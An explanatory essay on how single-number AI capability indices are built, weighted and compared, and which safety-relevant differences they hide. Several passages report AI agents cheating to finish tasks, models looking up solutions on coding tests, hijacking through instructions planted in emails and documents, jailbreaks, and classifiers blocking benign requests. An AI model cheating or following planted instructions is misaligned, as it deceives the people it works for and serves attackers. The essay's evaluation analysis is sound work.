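# What single-number AI capability indices hide about safety-relevant differences between models

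## What a single capability number is and what it is used for

A capability index summarises an AI model's results on many tests of ability as one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, as Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A reader who sees the tie might conclude that the two models would do any given job equally well, are equally dangerous if misused, and are equally honest when working unsupervised.

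Neither conclusion follows. The tie does carry information, though, and how much depends on how people build such numbers.

A single capability number is built from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, repairs to real software or simulated office projects, and the result is usually a percentage. Any one benchmark covers a narrow slice of what a model can do and is useful only for a limited time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can't separate models that all score 0% or all score 100%, even if some are better than others. It can only separate models that score in between, and models improve so fast that they don't stay in that range for long.

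An index avoids this problem by combining easy, old tests with hard, new ones. Epoch AI can then place a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on one scale, even though no single test could distinguish each of them from models of similar ability. An index can also be built without running new tests. Ho and colleagues used only existing results, from around 40 benchmarks and about 200 models.

### Who reads these numbers

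The most obvious users of a capability index are people choosing a model to build on. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its Intelligence Index as a synthesis metric for developers. A sensible buyer uses the index to shortlist models and other figures to decide how to use them, as O’Shei (2026) does in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. He starts from Fable 5.2's leading score of 65, then considers the 45 minutes and $26.54 it needed for an average task, and concludes that it suits overnight work where nobody is waiting for an answer.

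Journalists tend to use the same numbers to rank models. In June 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. ProPakistani reported that the one-point difference put Anthropic in the lead for the first time in over a year, and reprinted a social media post about GPT-5.5 Pro's "dethroning".

Forecasters care more about how fast the top score rises than about which model holds it. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that feature had gained 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, and could reliably detect the change within two to three months. Tracking progress is probably the use that suits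 a single number best, because a trend line needs one quantity that keeps its meaning for years, and small errors about individual models have little effect on the trend.

Governments both read indices and make them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has its own aggregate capability scale, which covers five domains. In April 2026 CAISI used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch put that figure in its headline, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AI developers use indices too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card for those models, the safety document that OpenAI issues with a release, and one of its headings is "OpenAI Epoch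 Capabilities Index".

### Composite indicators

Statisticians had most of this argument earlier, about scores for countries. They call a single score compiled from several measures a composite indicator, and by 2006 one review had counted more than 160 of them, on subjects from competitiveness to sustainability. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a composite indicator as individual indicators "compiled into a single index on the basis of an underlying model". Ideally, it measures something with several dimensions that no single indicator could capture.

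The handbook's running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures, including patents, internet use, telephones and years of schooling. The handbook lists ten steps for building such an index, five of which matter most for AI. It treats weighting and aggregation as a single step, but the two are easier to follow separately.

The makers begin with a framework that states what they want to measure and what its parts are. The handbook says this framework should be based on what is desirable to measure, not on whatever data happen to exist. The makers then choose the components, which for an AI index are tests. This step is clearly difficult for AI indices. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* lists diversity, economic value and wide use among its criteria for benchmarks, but Epoch AI also draws on scores that developers chose to report about their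 own models. It runs its own tests and collects independent ones to limit the resulting bias.

Normalisation puts the components on a common scale. Patents per head and years of schooling can't be meaningfully added until they are converted, and neither can the results of different AI tests. For one component of its index, Artificial Analysis has judges compare pairs of submissions and turns their verdicts into an Elo rating, as used in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to make the rating fit with percentages, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. The two constants are a choice, and different ones would move the models' scores further apart or closer together.

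Weighting decides how much each component counts. The handbook describes gross domestic product as the easy case, because economic theory supplies the weights in the form of prices. AI skills have no such prices, so whoever builds an index has to choose the weights. Artificial Analysis makes the reasonable choice of giving a quarter of its index each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

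Aggregation is the formula that joins everything up. The most common is a weighted sum:

score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_QI_Q

Here each I is a model's normalised result on one component, each w is that component's weight, and the weights add up to 1. In this kind of sum, a high result on one component can make up for a low result on another, and the handbook recommends that index makers decide deliberately whether to allow that.

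Finally, the makers check robustness by rebuilding the index under other defensible choices, such as dropping a component or changing the weights, to see how far scores and ranks move. The handbook recommends publishing both scores and ranks with uncertainty bounds.

The benefits the handbook lists are real. A composite indicator is easier to interpret than many separate measures, can track progress over time, and helps the public hold someone to account. It also gives readers less to look at without discarding the underlying data. This last benefit applies to AI too. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate test results behind its score, and Epoch AI publishes its code.

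But a poorly built indicator can mislead policymakers, and even a decent one may lead people to simplistic conclusions. Interested parties can misuse an opaque indicator to support a policy they already wanted, or fight over the weights. Of the dangers listed, the two most relevant to AI safety are that a composite may hide serious failings in some dimensions, and that it can lead to bad policy when its makers leave out whatever is hard to measure.

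The handbook describes a standing dispute over whether composites are good or bad in themselves, but does not try to settle it. "Aggregators" think a single summary number can capture something real and wins attention, while "non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of separate indicators because they find any weighting arbitrary. In the handbook's view, a composite should start a discussion, which seems a fair standard for an AI index too.

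### An average or an inference

AI indices come in two families, and the same-looking number means something different in each.

Artificial Analysis defines its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, so a score of 65 is correct by definition if the tests ran properly. A critic can object to the tests or the weights but cannot say that the "true" score was 63. Artificial Analysis concedes that the index may not apply to every use, but says it is confident that no other existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison.

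Epoch AI and CAISI use a statistical model to infer their scores. They assume that each AI model has a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that produces its results on all the tests, and the score is an estimate of that ability. In Ho and colleagues' version, each AI model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and another for how sharply scores climb as capability rises. The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the observed results. Epoch AI compares the outcome to an IQ test, in the sense of a broad ability that is useful across many tasks.

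An inferred score assumes that one quantity accounts for most of the pattern, so it can be wrong in a way that an average cannot. Ho and colleagues call that assumption over-simplified but argue that it is still useful. Their rankings look plausible, which is some evidence in their favour. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

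Inferring a capability score from benchmark results has a large practical advantage over averaging them, because models need not all take the same tests. Epoch AI builds ECI from 41 benchmarks but requires results on only four before it scores a model. Averaging would require a method for handling every missing result.

The units also differ. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task, so a 50% chance becomes about 75%. Both families still fit the handbook's definition, and Epoch AI calls ECI a composite metric.

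### Ability, danger and behaviour

All of these indices aim to measure general ability, or how well a model does across a broad range of tasks. A single number hides how a model's ability varies across those tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores from an earlier ECI fit, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score also does not show that a model is good enough to do a job. When Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

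Someone worried about safety usually wants to know about more than general ability, including dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm if misused. One example is developing software exploits (working attacks on a flaw in a program). Dangerous capabilities surely overlap with general ability, since writing an exploit takes programming skill. But evaluators test them separately, and Epoch AI keeps a Cyber ECI that includes many benchmarks absent from the general index.

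A model can also do more than the public can get it to do, because developers add safeguards, which are training or surrounding software that makes a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model could be therefore switch safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and warned that the results do not describe the models in public use.

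A less capable model can also have weaker safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. But Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, whereas UK AISI and CAISI had to disable the US models' safeguards to test them. It is not obvious from the step counts which model poses the greater risk to the public, and a general capability index would help even less.

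Safety behaviour is what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do, when it could cheat, deceive, be hijacked or assist harm. The security company Gray Swan measures several kinds of it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats to finish. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Fable 5.2. Both are low compared with the worst model's 62.8%, but Fable 5.2's rate is about five times GPT-6.2 Astra's, even though the two models roughly tie on ECI.

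An index mostly measures success at tasks, but the boundary between capability and behaviour is a little blurred. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives 5% of its index to a model's tendency not to guess when it does not know the answer, which is arguably behaviour.

### When two scores count as equal

Two models have the "same score", or are at parity, when their index scores differ by less than the index's uncertainty. If the publisher gives no uncertainty, the person making the comparison states a small margin and uses that instead. Any score would change slightly with different questions or another run of the same tests, so a gap smaller than that variation is no evidence that one model is better.

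Epoch AI's 90% intervals for four leading models of 2024 and 2025 are about three to five points wide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were similarly wide, the one-point "dethroning" of June 2026 was effectively a tie.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap somewhat while the evidence still favours one model. Epoch AI now has a better method, described in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, which allows direct comparisons between models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) used it to give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The 72% figure leaves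 more than a one-in-four chance that Claude Opus 5.5 is the more capable model, so it makes sense to treat those two as level, but not GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

When a publisher reports only whole numbers, readers have to allow for uncertainty themselves. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, with no uncertainty interval. Rounding alone could turn a tiny difference into a one-point gap, so readers should allow a margin of error of at least about one point. Models that are level on one index may also not be level on another. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on ECI, but Fable 5.2 leads by about three points on the Intelligence Index.

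Even a published interval leaves out uncertainty about the makers' modelling choices, some of which change the scores. Tim H (2026) points to a seemingly trivial one in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The S-shaped curve behind ECI approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the fit needs a rule for perfect results, and the scores depend on which rule Epoch AI picks.

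## Which tests go into the index, and in what configuration models take them

The choice of which tests to include matters much more than how to treat perfect scores. If no test in the index measures an ability, two models can differ enormously in that ability without any effect on their index scores.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fully specifies version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, in use since November 2026. The table lists the index's nine components and their nominal weights, the share of the index that its makers assign to each.

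| Category | Component | What the model has to do | Nominal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce reports and other files for simulated business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
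| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete software and system tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
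| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | 15% (10% for accuracy, 5% for not hallucinating) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

Five of these components, with 60% of the weight, mainly test agentic ability, the ability to use tools to complete long tasks with many steps. The suite is mostly text and in English. So a high score mostly means a model is good at long office, coding and research tasks in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately.

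At most 10% of the index's weight relates to safety. Half of that is for not hallucinating, which rewards a model for declining to guess. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 tried to answer 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. At a weight of 5%, a nine-point difference like that moves the index by only 0.45 points, which can disappear when scores are rounded to whole numbers.

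The other 5% comes from AutomationBench-AA. Some of its checks are guardrails, which are conditions that hold when a task begins and that the model must not break while doing it. A model that breaks one scores zero for that task. Otherwise it scores the percentage of objectives it completed, so a model can also score badly because it is bad at using office software. Counting the whole 5% as safety therefore overstates how much of the index measures safety.

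FrontierCode penalizes one form of cheating by giving a run zero if a scanner catches the model looking up the solution. An honest failure can also score zero, and the average doesn't distinguish the two, so readers can't tell from the index how often a model cheats.

The index doesn't test whether a model refuses to help with an attack, deceives the person it works for, or resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers refusal and hijacking, but reports those results separately from its overall capability score. Evaluators planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and counted how often the model carried out the attacker's task. They also sent GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It refused most of them, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building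 working exploits.

### Epoch AI's selection rules

Epoch AI draws on a wider set of tests. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 in the current ECI, up from 41, with scores for 264 models. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Each of these criteria narrows what the number can mean, though all are sensible for a measure of general ability.

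Looking for economic value favours tasks that somebody would pay a person to do. Refusing to help a criminal is valuable to society but isn't a job, so this search is unlikely to turn it up. (Epoch AI applies the criterion loosely, since its list also includes chess puzzles.)

Index makers have good reason to drop saturated tests, which no longer separate the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, for this reason in June. Its version of CritPt also leaves out 30 of the 70 physics problems because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. As a result, the index concentrates on what leading models still get wrong, and a new model that fails at things its rivals do reliably may not score any lower. Epoch AI's index has less of this problem because it keeps many old, easy tests.

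Widely used benchmarks are useful for an index because results exist for many models, but their popularity also gives developers a reason to optimise for them. Epoch AI accepts that ECI can overestimate some models as a result. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) optimise more aggressively, in which case ECI would understate how far these models trail the best proprietary ones.

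The diversity of tests in an index may matter less than one would expect. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models in the same order. For pairs of tests from different categories, the median was still 0.68. This is probably the best argument that the exact choice of tests doesn't matter much, because swapping one ability test for another will usually produce a similar order of models. There may still be exceptions, and agreement among ability tests is not evidence about how a model behaves.

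Some of the tests in Epoch AI's ECI measure potentially dangerous abilities. They include ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, and Cybench, another cybersecurity test. Success on these tests raises the score, as it should in a measure of ability, so part of a rise in ECI can come from a model getting better at hacking. ECI includes no well-known test of whether models refuse harmful requests, resist hijacking or deceive users.

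Epoch AI needs every result in ECI to fit on a scale from 0 to 1, so it leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena that produce Elo ratings, which have no maximum. ECI therefore lacks some evidence about which of two pieces of work a judge would prefer. Artificial Analysis does include such a test, AA-Briefcase, in which judges compare the quality of analysis and presentation. A model that writes unusually polished reports could therefore score higher on the Artificial Analysis index but not on ECI.

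The other rule is the minimum of four benchmark results per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a stricter version, which requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after adjustments for guessing and for errors in the tests. One model's ECI may still come from four tests and another's from thirty, with little overlap between them, and readers have to trust the statistical model to make the two comparable. Governments sometimes have to use fewer tests. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on their scale of cyber ability using a single benchmark, so they gave it a wider uncertainty interval than the other models.

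### Two months behind or eight

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing who did well on them. These were the results, as percentages of tasks solved, with CAISI's inferred ability score in the last row:

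| Test | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
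| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Overall score | All five | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

On a plain average of the five science and mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 90.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 88.8%, so anyone who used only those tests would call DeepSeek slightly better. On the other four tests, DeepSeek averages 49% and Opus 62%. A person could defend either set as a measure of "intelligence".

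DeepSeek does not seem to have misreported anything. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, partly to check its own set-up, and reproduced the developer's figure. The disagreement is about which tests to look at. Part of the explanation may be that developers train towards well-known public tests. DeepSeek trailed Opus by only 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but by 16 on PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and by 17 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used, which are also not public. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges drawn from a university's online platform. The model may simply be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

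CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2 two months later. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 points below it on PortBench.

Committing to a suite in advance rules out only one kind of bias. CAISI still had to choose the tests, and someone else could commit in advance to a different suite on which DeepSeek did better. The size of the gap between American and Chinese models remains in dispute, but CAISI's estimate of eight months is better evidence than DeepSeek's estimate of two, because a developer that chooses which results to report has an incentive to choose flattering ones.

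In the same table, DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) and GPT-5.4 mini (749) nearly tie. Their intervals overlap, and on CAISI's scale a 51-point gap would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 57%. CAISI treated the two as similar and used GPT-5.4 mini as its reference for cost; DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests. The single number summarizes this pair well. On the eight tests both models took, their results differ by at most seven points, and on six of those tests by at most three.

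But the closeness is only in ability. CAISI warns in its report on GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and anyone can host DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI keeps control of GPT-5.4 mini, a difference that would matter far more than 51 points to someone worried about misuse.

### One model, several scores

An index scores a configuration, which is a model together with the settings, tools and safeguards it had during the test. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at five effort levels, its scores ranged from 58 to 66, and the highest level used 11 times as much output as the lowest. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at its own highest setting and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, so the choice of effort level could put Fable 5.1 ahead of both or behind both. Prompts also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 and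 found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all the settings that people have tried. This is a reasonable way to estimate the upper end of a model's ability. But the best setting may differ from one benchmark to the next, so an ECI score can reflect a combination of settings that no user ever runs.

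Safeguards are the part of the configuration that matters most for safety, and they were prominent in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts were answered by an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, an arrangement called fallback. Developers who connected to Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal unless they switched fallback on.

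Evaluators therefore had to decide what to measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched fallback on and gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9, the highest on its index at the time. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly scientific questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) separately reported that the rate ranged from 2% on the office tasks in GDPval-AA to 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. So the score fairly describes what a customer would have received, but it partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

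The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once counting the fallback answers and once treating each task with a fallback answer as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both scores for the next version.

| Model | Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback treated as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
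| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index (overall) | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Fable 5 lost nearly 38 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and fell to 94th place. Its overall index score fell by only about 0.2 points, presumably because few of the index's tasks set off the classifiers. A biologist and a lawyer could see the same overall score but have very different experiences of the product.

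Most of the drop reflects questions that Fable 5 never got to answer, so 55.56% shouldn't be read as a measure of scientific knowledge. Exam questions are also a harmless use of a model. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign requests, and describes this as a deliberate safety margin. When evaluators count refusals as failures, a developer that adds stricter safeguards gets a lower capability score, even if the underlying model is just as capable.

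Safeguards can also change after a model is tested. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. The evaluation company Mercor retested it in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. On Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, with almost all of the loss in debugging. On its benchmark of professional office work, the score barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Anyone who had bought Fable 5 for debugging because of its June score would have ended up with a model that had the same name but was worse at debugging.

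Evaluators can also switch off only some of the safeguards. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with leading American models, it measured the maximum ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards disabled. These are protections outside the model, such as Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI left on the model-level safeguards, which are the refusals that developers train into a model. For the hijacking and misuse tests, it used the publicly available versions. One report can therefore contain results for two configurations of Opus 4.8, and a reader who combined them would be describing a product that doesn't exist, with the full ability of the version without system-level safeguards and the caution of the public one.

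Which configuration to test depends on the question. A company choosing a model should want results for the version on sale, with refusals and fallback included, because its staff will encounter both. A government asking what a developer has built, or what might happen if someone stole it, needs the result with safeguards off. To judge what a member of the public could do with the model today, evaluators have to test the public version and also try to get around its protections, usually with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals).

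People who download an open-weight model can modify it to remove its trained refusals, so the relevant configuration to test is the one without them. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 in that configuration. It describes its misuse results as a lower bound because they measure only what people can get from the model through prompting.

Makers of capability indices can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they don't claim to measure safety. Adding more safety tests might even make the number less informative. If a model's score then rose by two points, nobody could tell from the total whether the model had become more skilled or more careful.

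A reader who takes a high score as a sign of safety has probably misread the index. Still, caution can raise or lower the total. Declining to guess raises a model's score on the Intelligence Index, while a CritPt problem scores zero if a provider's safety filter blocks the answer. The total doesn't show the size of either effect.

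## How weights are set and what they do in practice

After choosing the tests, an index's developers must decide how much each one counts. The index score I is the sum of wᵢxᵢ over all the components, where xᵢ is a model's normalised score on component i and wᵢ is that component's nominal weight.

The weights can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 60, 60, 40 and 40 on four categories, and model B scores 40, 40, 60 and 60. With equal weights, both score 50. With weights of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, A scores 52 and B scores 48.

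A four-point gap is large on a real index. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported scores of 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for Kimi K3, so three points separated the top three models.

The weights in the example are also plausible. Until June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave each of its four categories 25%. It then changed the weights to emphasise agentic tasks, with 34% for agents, 24% for coding, 24% for scientific reasoning and 18% for general. In October it returned to 25% each. If A's strong categories were agents and coding, the June change alone would have turned a tie between the two models into a lead for A of 51.6 to 48.4.

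A and B are deliberately lopsided. If they differed by 5 points in each category instead of 20, the same unequal weights would separate them by only one point, but that was also Fable 5's entire lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How scaling changes a weight

Normalisation looks like a technical preliminary, but it affects the result in the same way as a weight. One common method, min-max, sets the lowest result to 0 and the highest to 1:

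x = (X − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Another is the standard score, which measures how far a result lies from the average, in units of the typical spread:

x = (X − average) / standard deviation

Under min-max scaling, one extreme result squeezes all the others together. The OECD handbook notes that min-max can also stretch a component with similar scores, so that small differences have a large effect on the index. Standard scores give every component the same spread, but the average and spread used to calculate them can change over time. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a statistical critique of composite indicators, points out that this makes it hard to compare scores from different years.

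For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to scores with a fixed formula, (Elo − 500) / 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating above 2,500 would not raise the score further. The component has a nominal weight of 15%, so a 100-point Elo gain adds 0.75 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add twice as much, 1.5 points, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

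Artificial Analysis says it may update these constants as models improve. That would be sensible, but it would also change the weighting in a way that the table of weights wouldn't show.

Even percentages involve a choice of scale. On a test with two options per question, a model that guesses gets about 50%, so only scores above that indicate ability. In 2024 Hugging Face, which ran a popular ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard, began rescaling scores so that guessing counts as zero. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that this amounts to reweighting the tests, and gives an example. One model scores 0 on a written-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and another scores 10 and 40. The first model has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, its 52 becomes 4, and the other model's 40, which is worse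 than guessing, becomes roughly 0. The second model then leads, about 5 to 2. This seems fairer, because neither model can really do the two-option test.

### Who sets the weights, and on what basis

According to the OECD handbook, equal weighting is still a judgment, since it implies that every component is worth the same, and it may disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about the right weights. The result also depends on whether categories or individual components are weighted equally. Artificial Analysis currently weights its four categories equally. If it weighted its nine components equally instead, knowledge work would rise from 25% to 33%, because that category contains three components and the others contain two each.

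The overall score in *FinTrace*, a test of AI agents on long financial tasks, is an unweighted mean of nine metrics. AI judges score six of them, so those six carry 67% of the weight. *FinTrace* (2026) reports that giving the judged and computed metrics half the weight each barely changed the ranking of 13 models.

Overlapping tests can also unbalance an index, because if two components measure nearly the same thing, that thing receives both weights. But the handbook warns against cutting a weight just because two components are correlated, since they may measure different things that people care about.

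Even a single benchmark has weights, because its designers chose how many questions to ask on each subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs ranked in the opposite order on science and on "art and sports". Adding science questions to such a test would favour different models than adding sports questions would.

If no weighting is neutral, an index's makers need a basis for choosing one, and one option is to ask experts. In budget allocation, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the components. The handbook recommends this method for at most 10 to 12 components, because people struggle to balance more. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare components two at a time, and a formula converts their answers into weights. Both methods at least make clear whose values the weights reflect.

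Statistical methods derive weights from the results. Principal component analysis finds the combination of components along which the models differ most. A drawback, according to the handbook, is that it plays down any component that doesn't correlate with the others. If honesty scores had little correlation with ability scores, the method would give the honesty test a low weight, however much people cared about honesty. Another method, CRITIC, which *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) uses to rate benchmarks, instead favours components that overlap less with the rest. So even when the weights are calculated from the data, somebody has to choose which feature of the data to reward.

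A third approach is to weight components by how people use models. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for several professions, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real tasks. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the legal index. Avoiding hallucination counts for 15% in law and finance, 10% in healthcare and 5% in strategy and operations.

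These weights are much easier to justify to a lawyer or an accountant than a single set for everyone. But how often a task comes up doesn't show how much harm a mistake could do. Avoiding invented drug doses has less weight in the healthcare index than avoiding invented figures has in the finance index, even though an invented dose could kill someone.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scorecard for models used in finance, suggests tying weights to an outcome. A firm would record whether its reviewers accepted or rejected each piece of AI-assisted work, then calculate which scores best predicted those decisions. This is probably the most convincing method where such an outcome exists, but nobody has agreed on one for "general ability".

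### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how much a model must gain on one component to cancel a loss on the other. Weights therefore act as exchange rates between components, although people tend to read them as statements of importance, however they were chosen.

The Artificial Analysis index gives accuracy on factual questions twice the weight of not hallucinating, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. It is more useful to ask buyers whether they would accept that trade than whether honesty is "half as important" as knowledge, because they can answer the first question.

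An exchange rate also doesn't reveal which components separate the models. For that, statisticians use the effective weight:

effective weight of component i = covariance of wᵢxᵢ with I / variance of I

The variance measures how much the index scores differ, and the covariance measures how much a component's contribution rises and falls with the total. The effective weights of all the components add up to 1.

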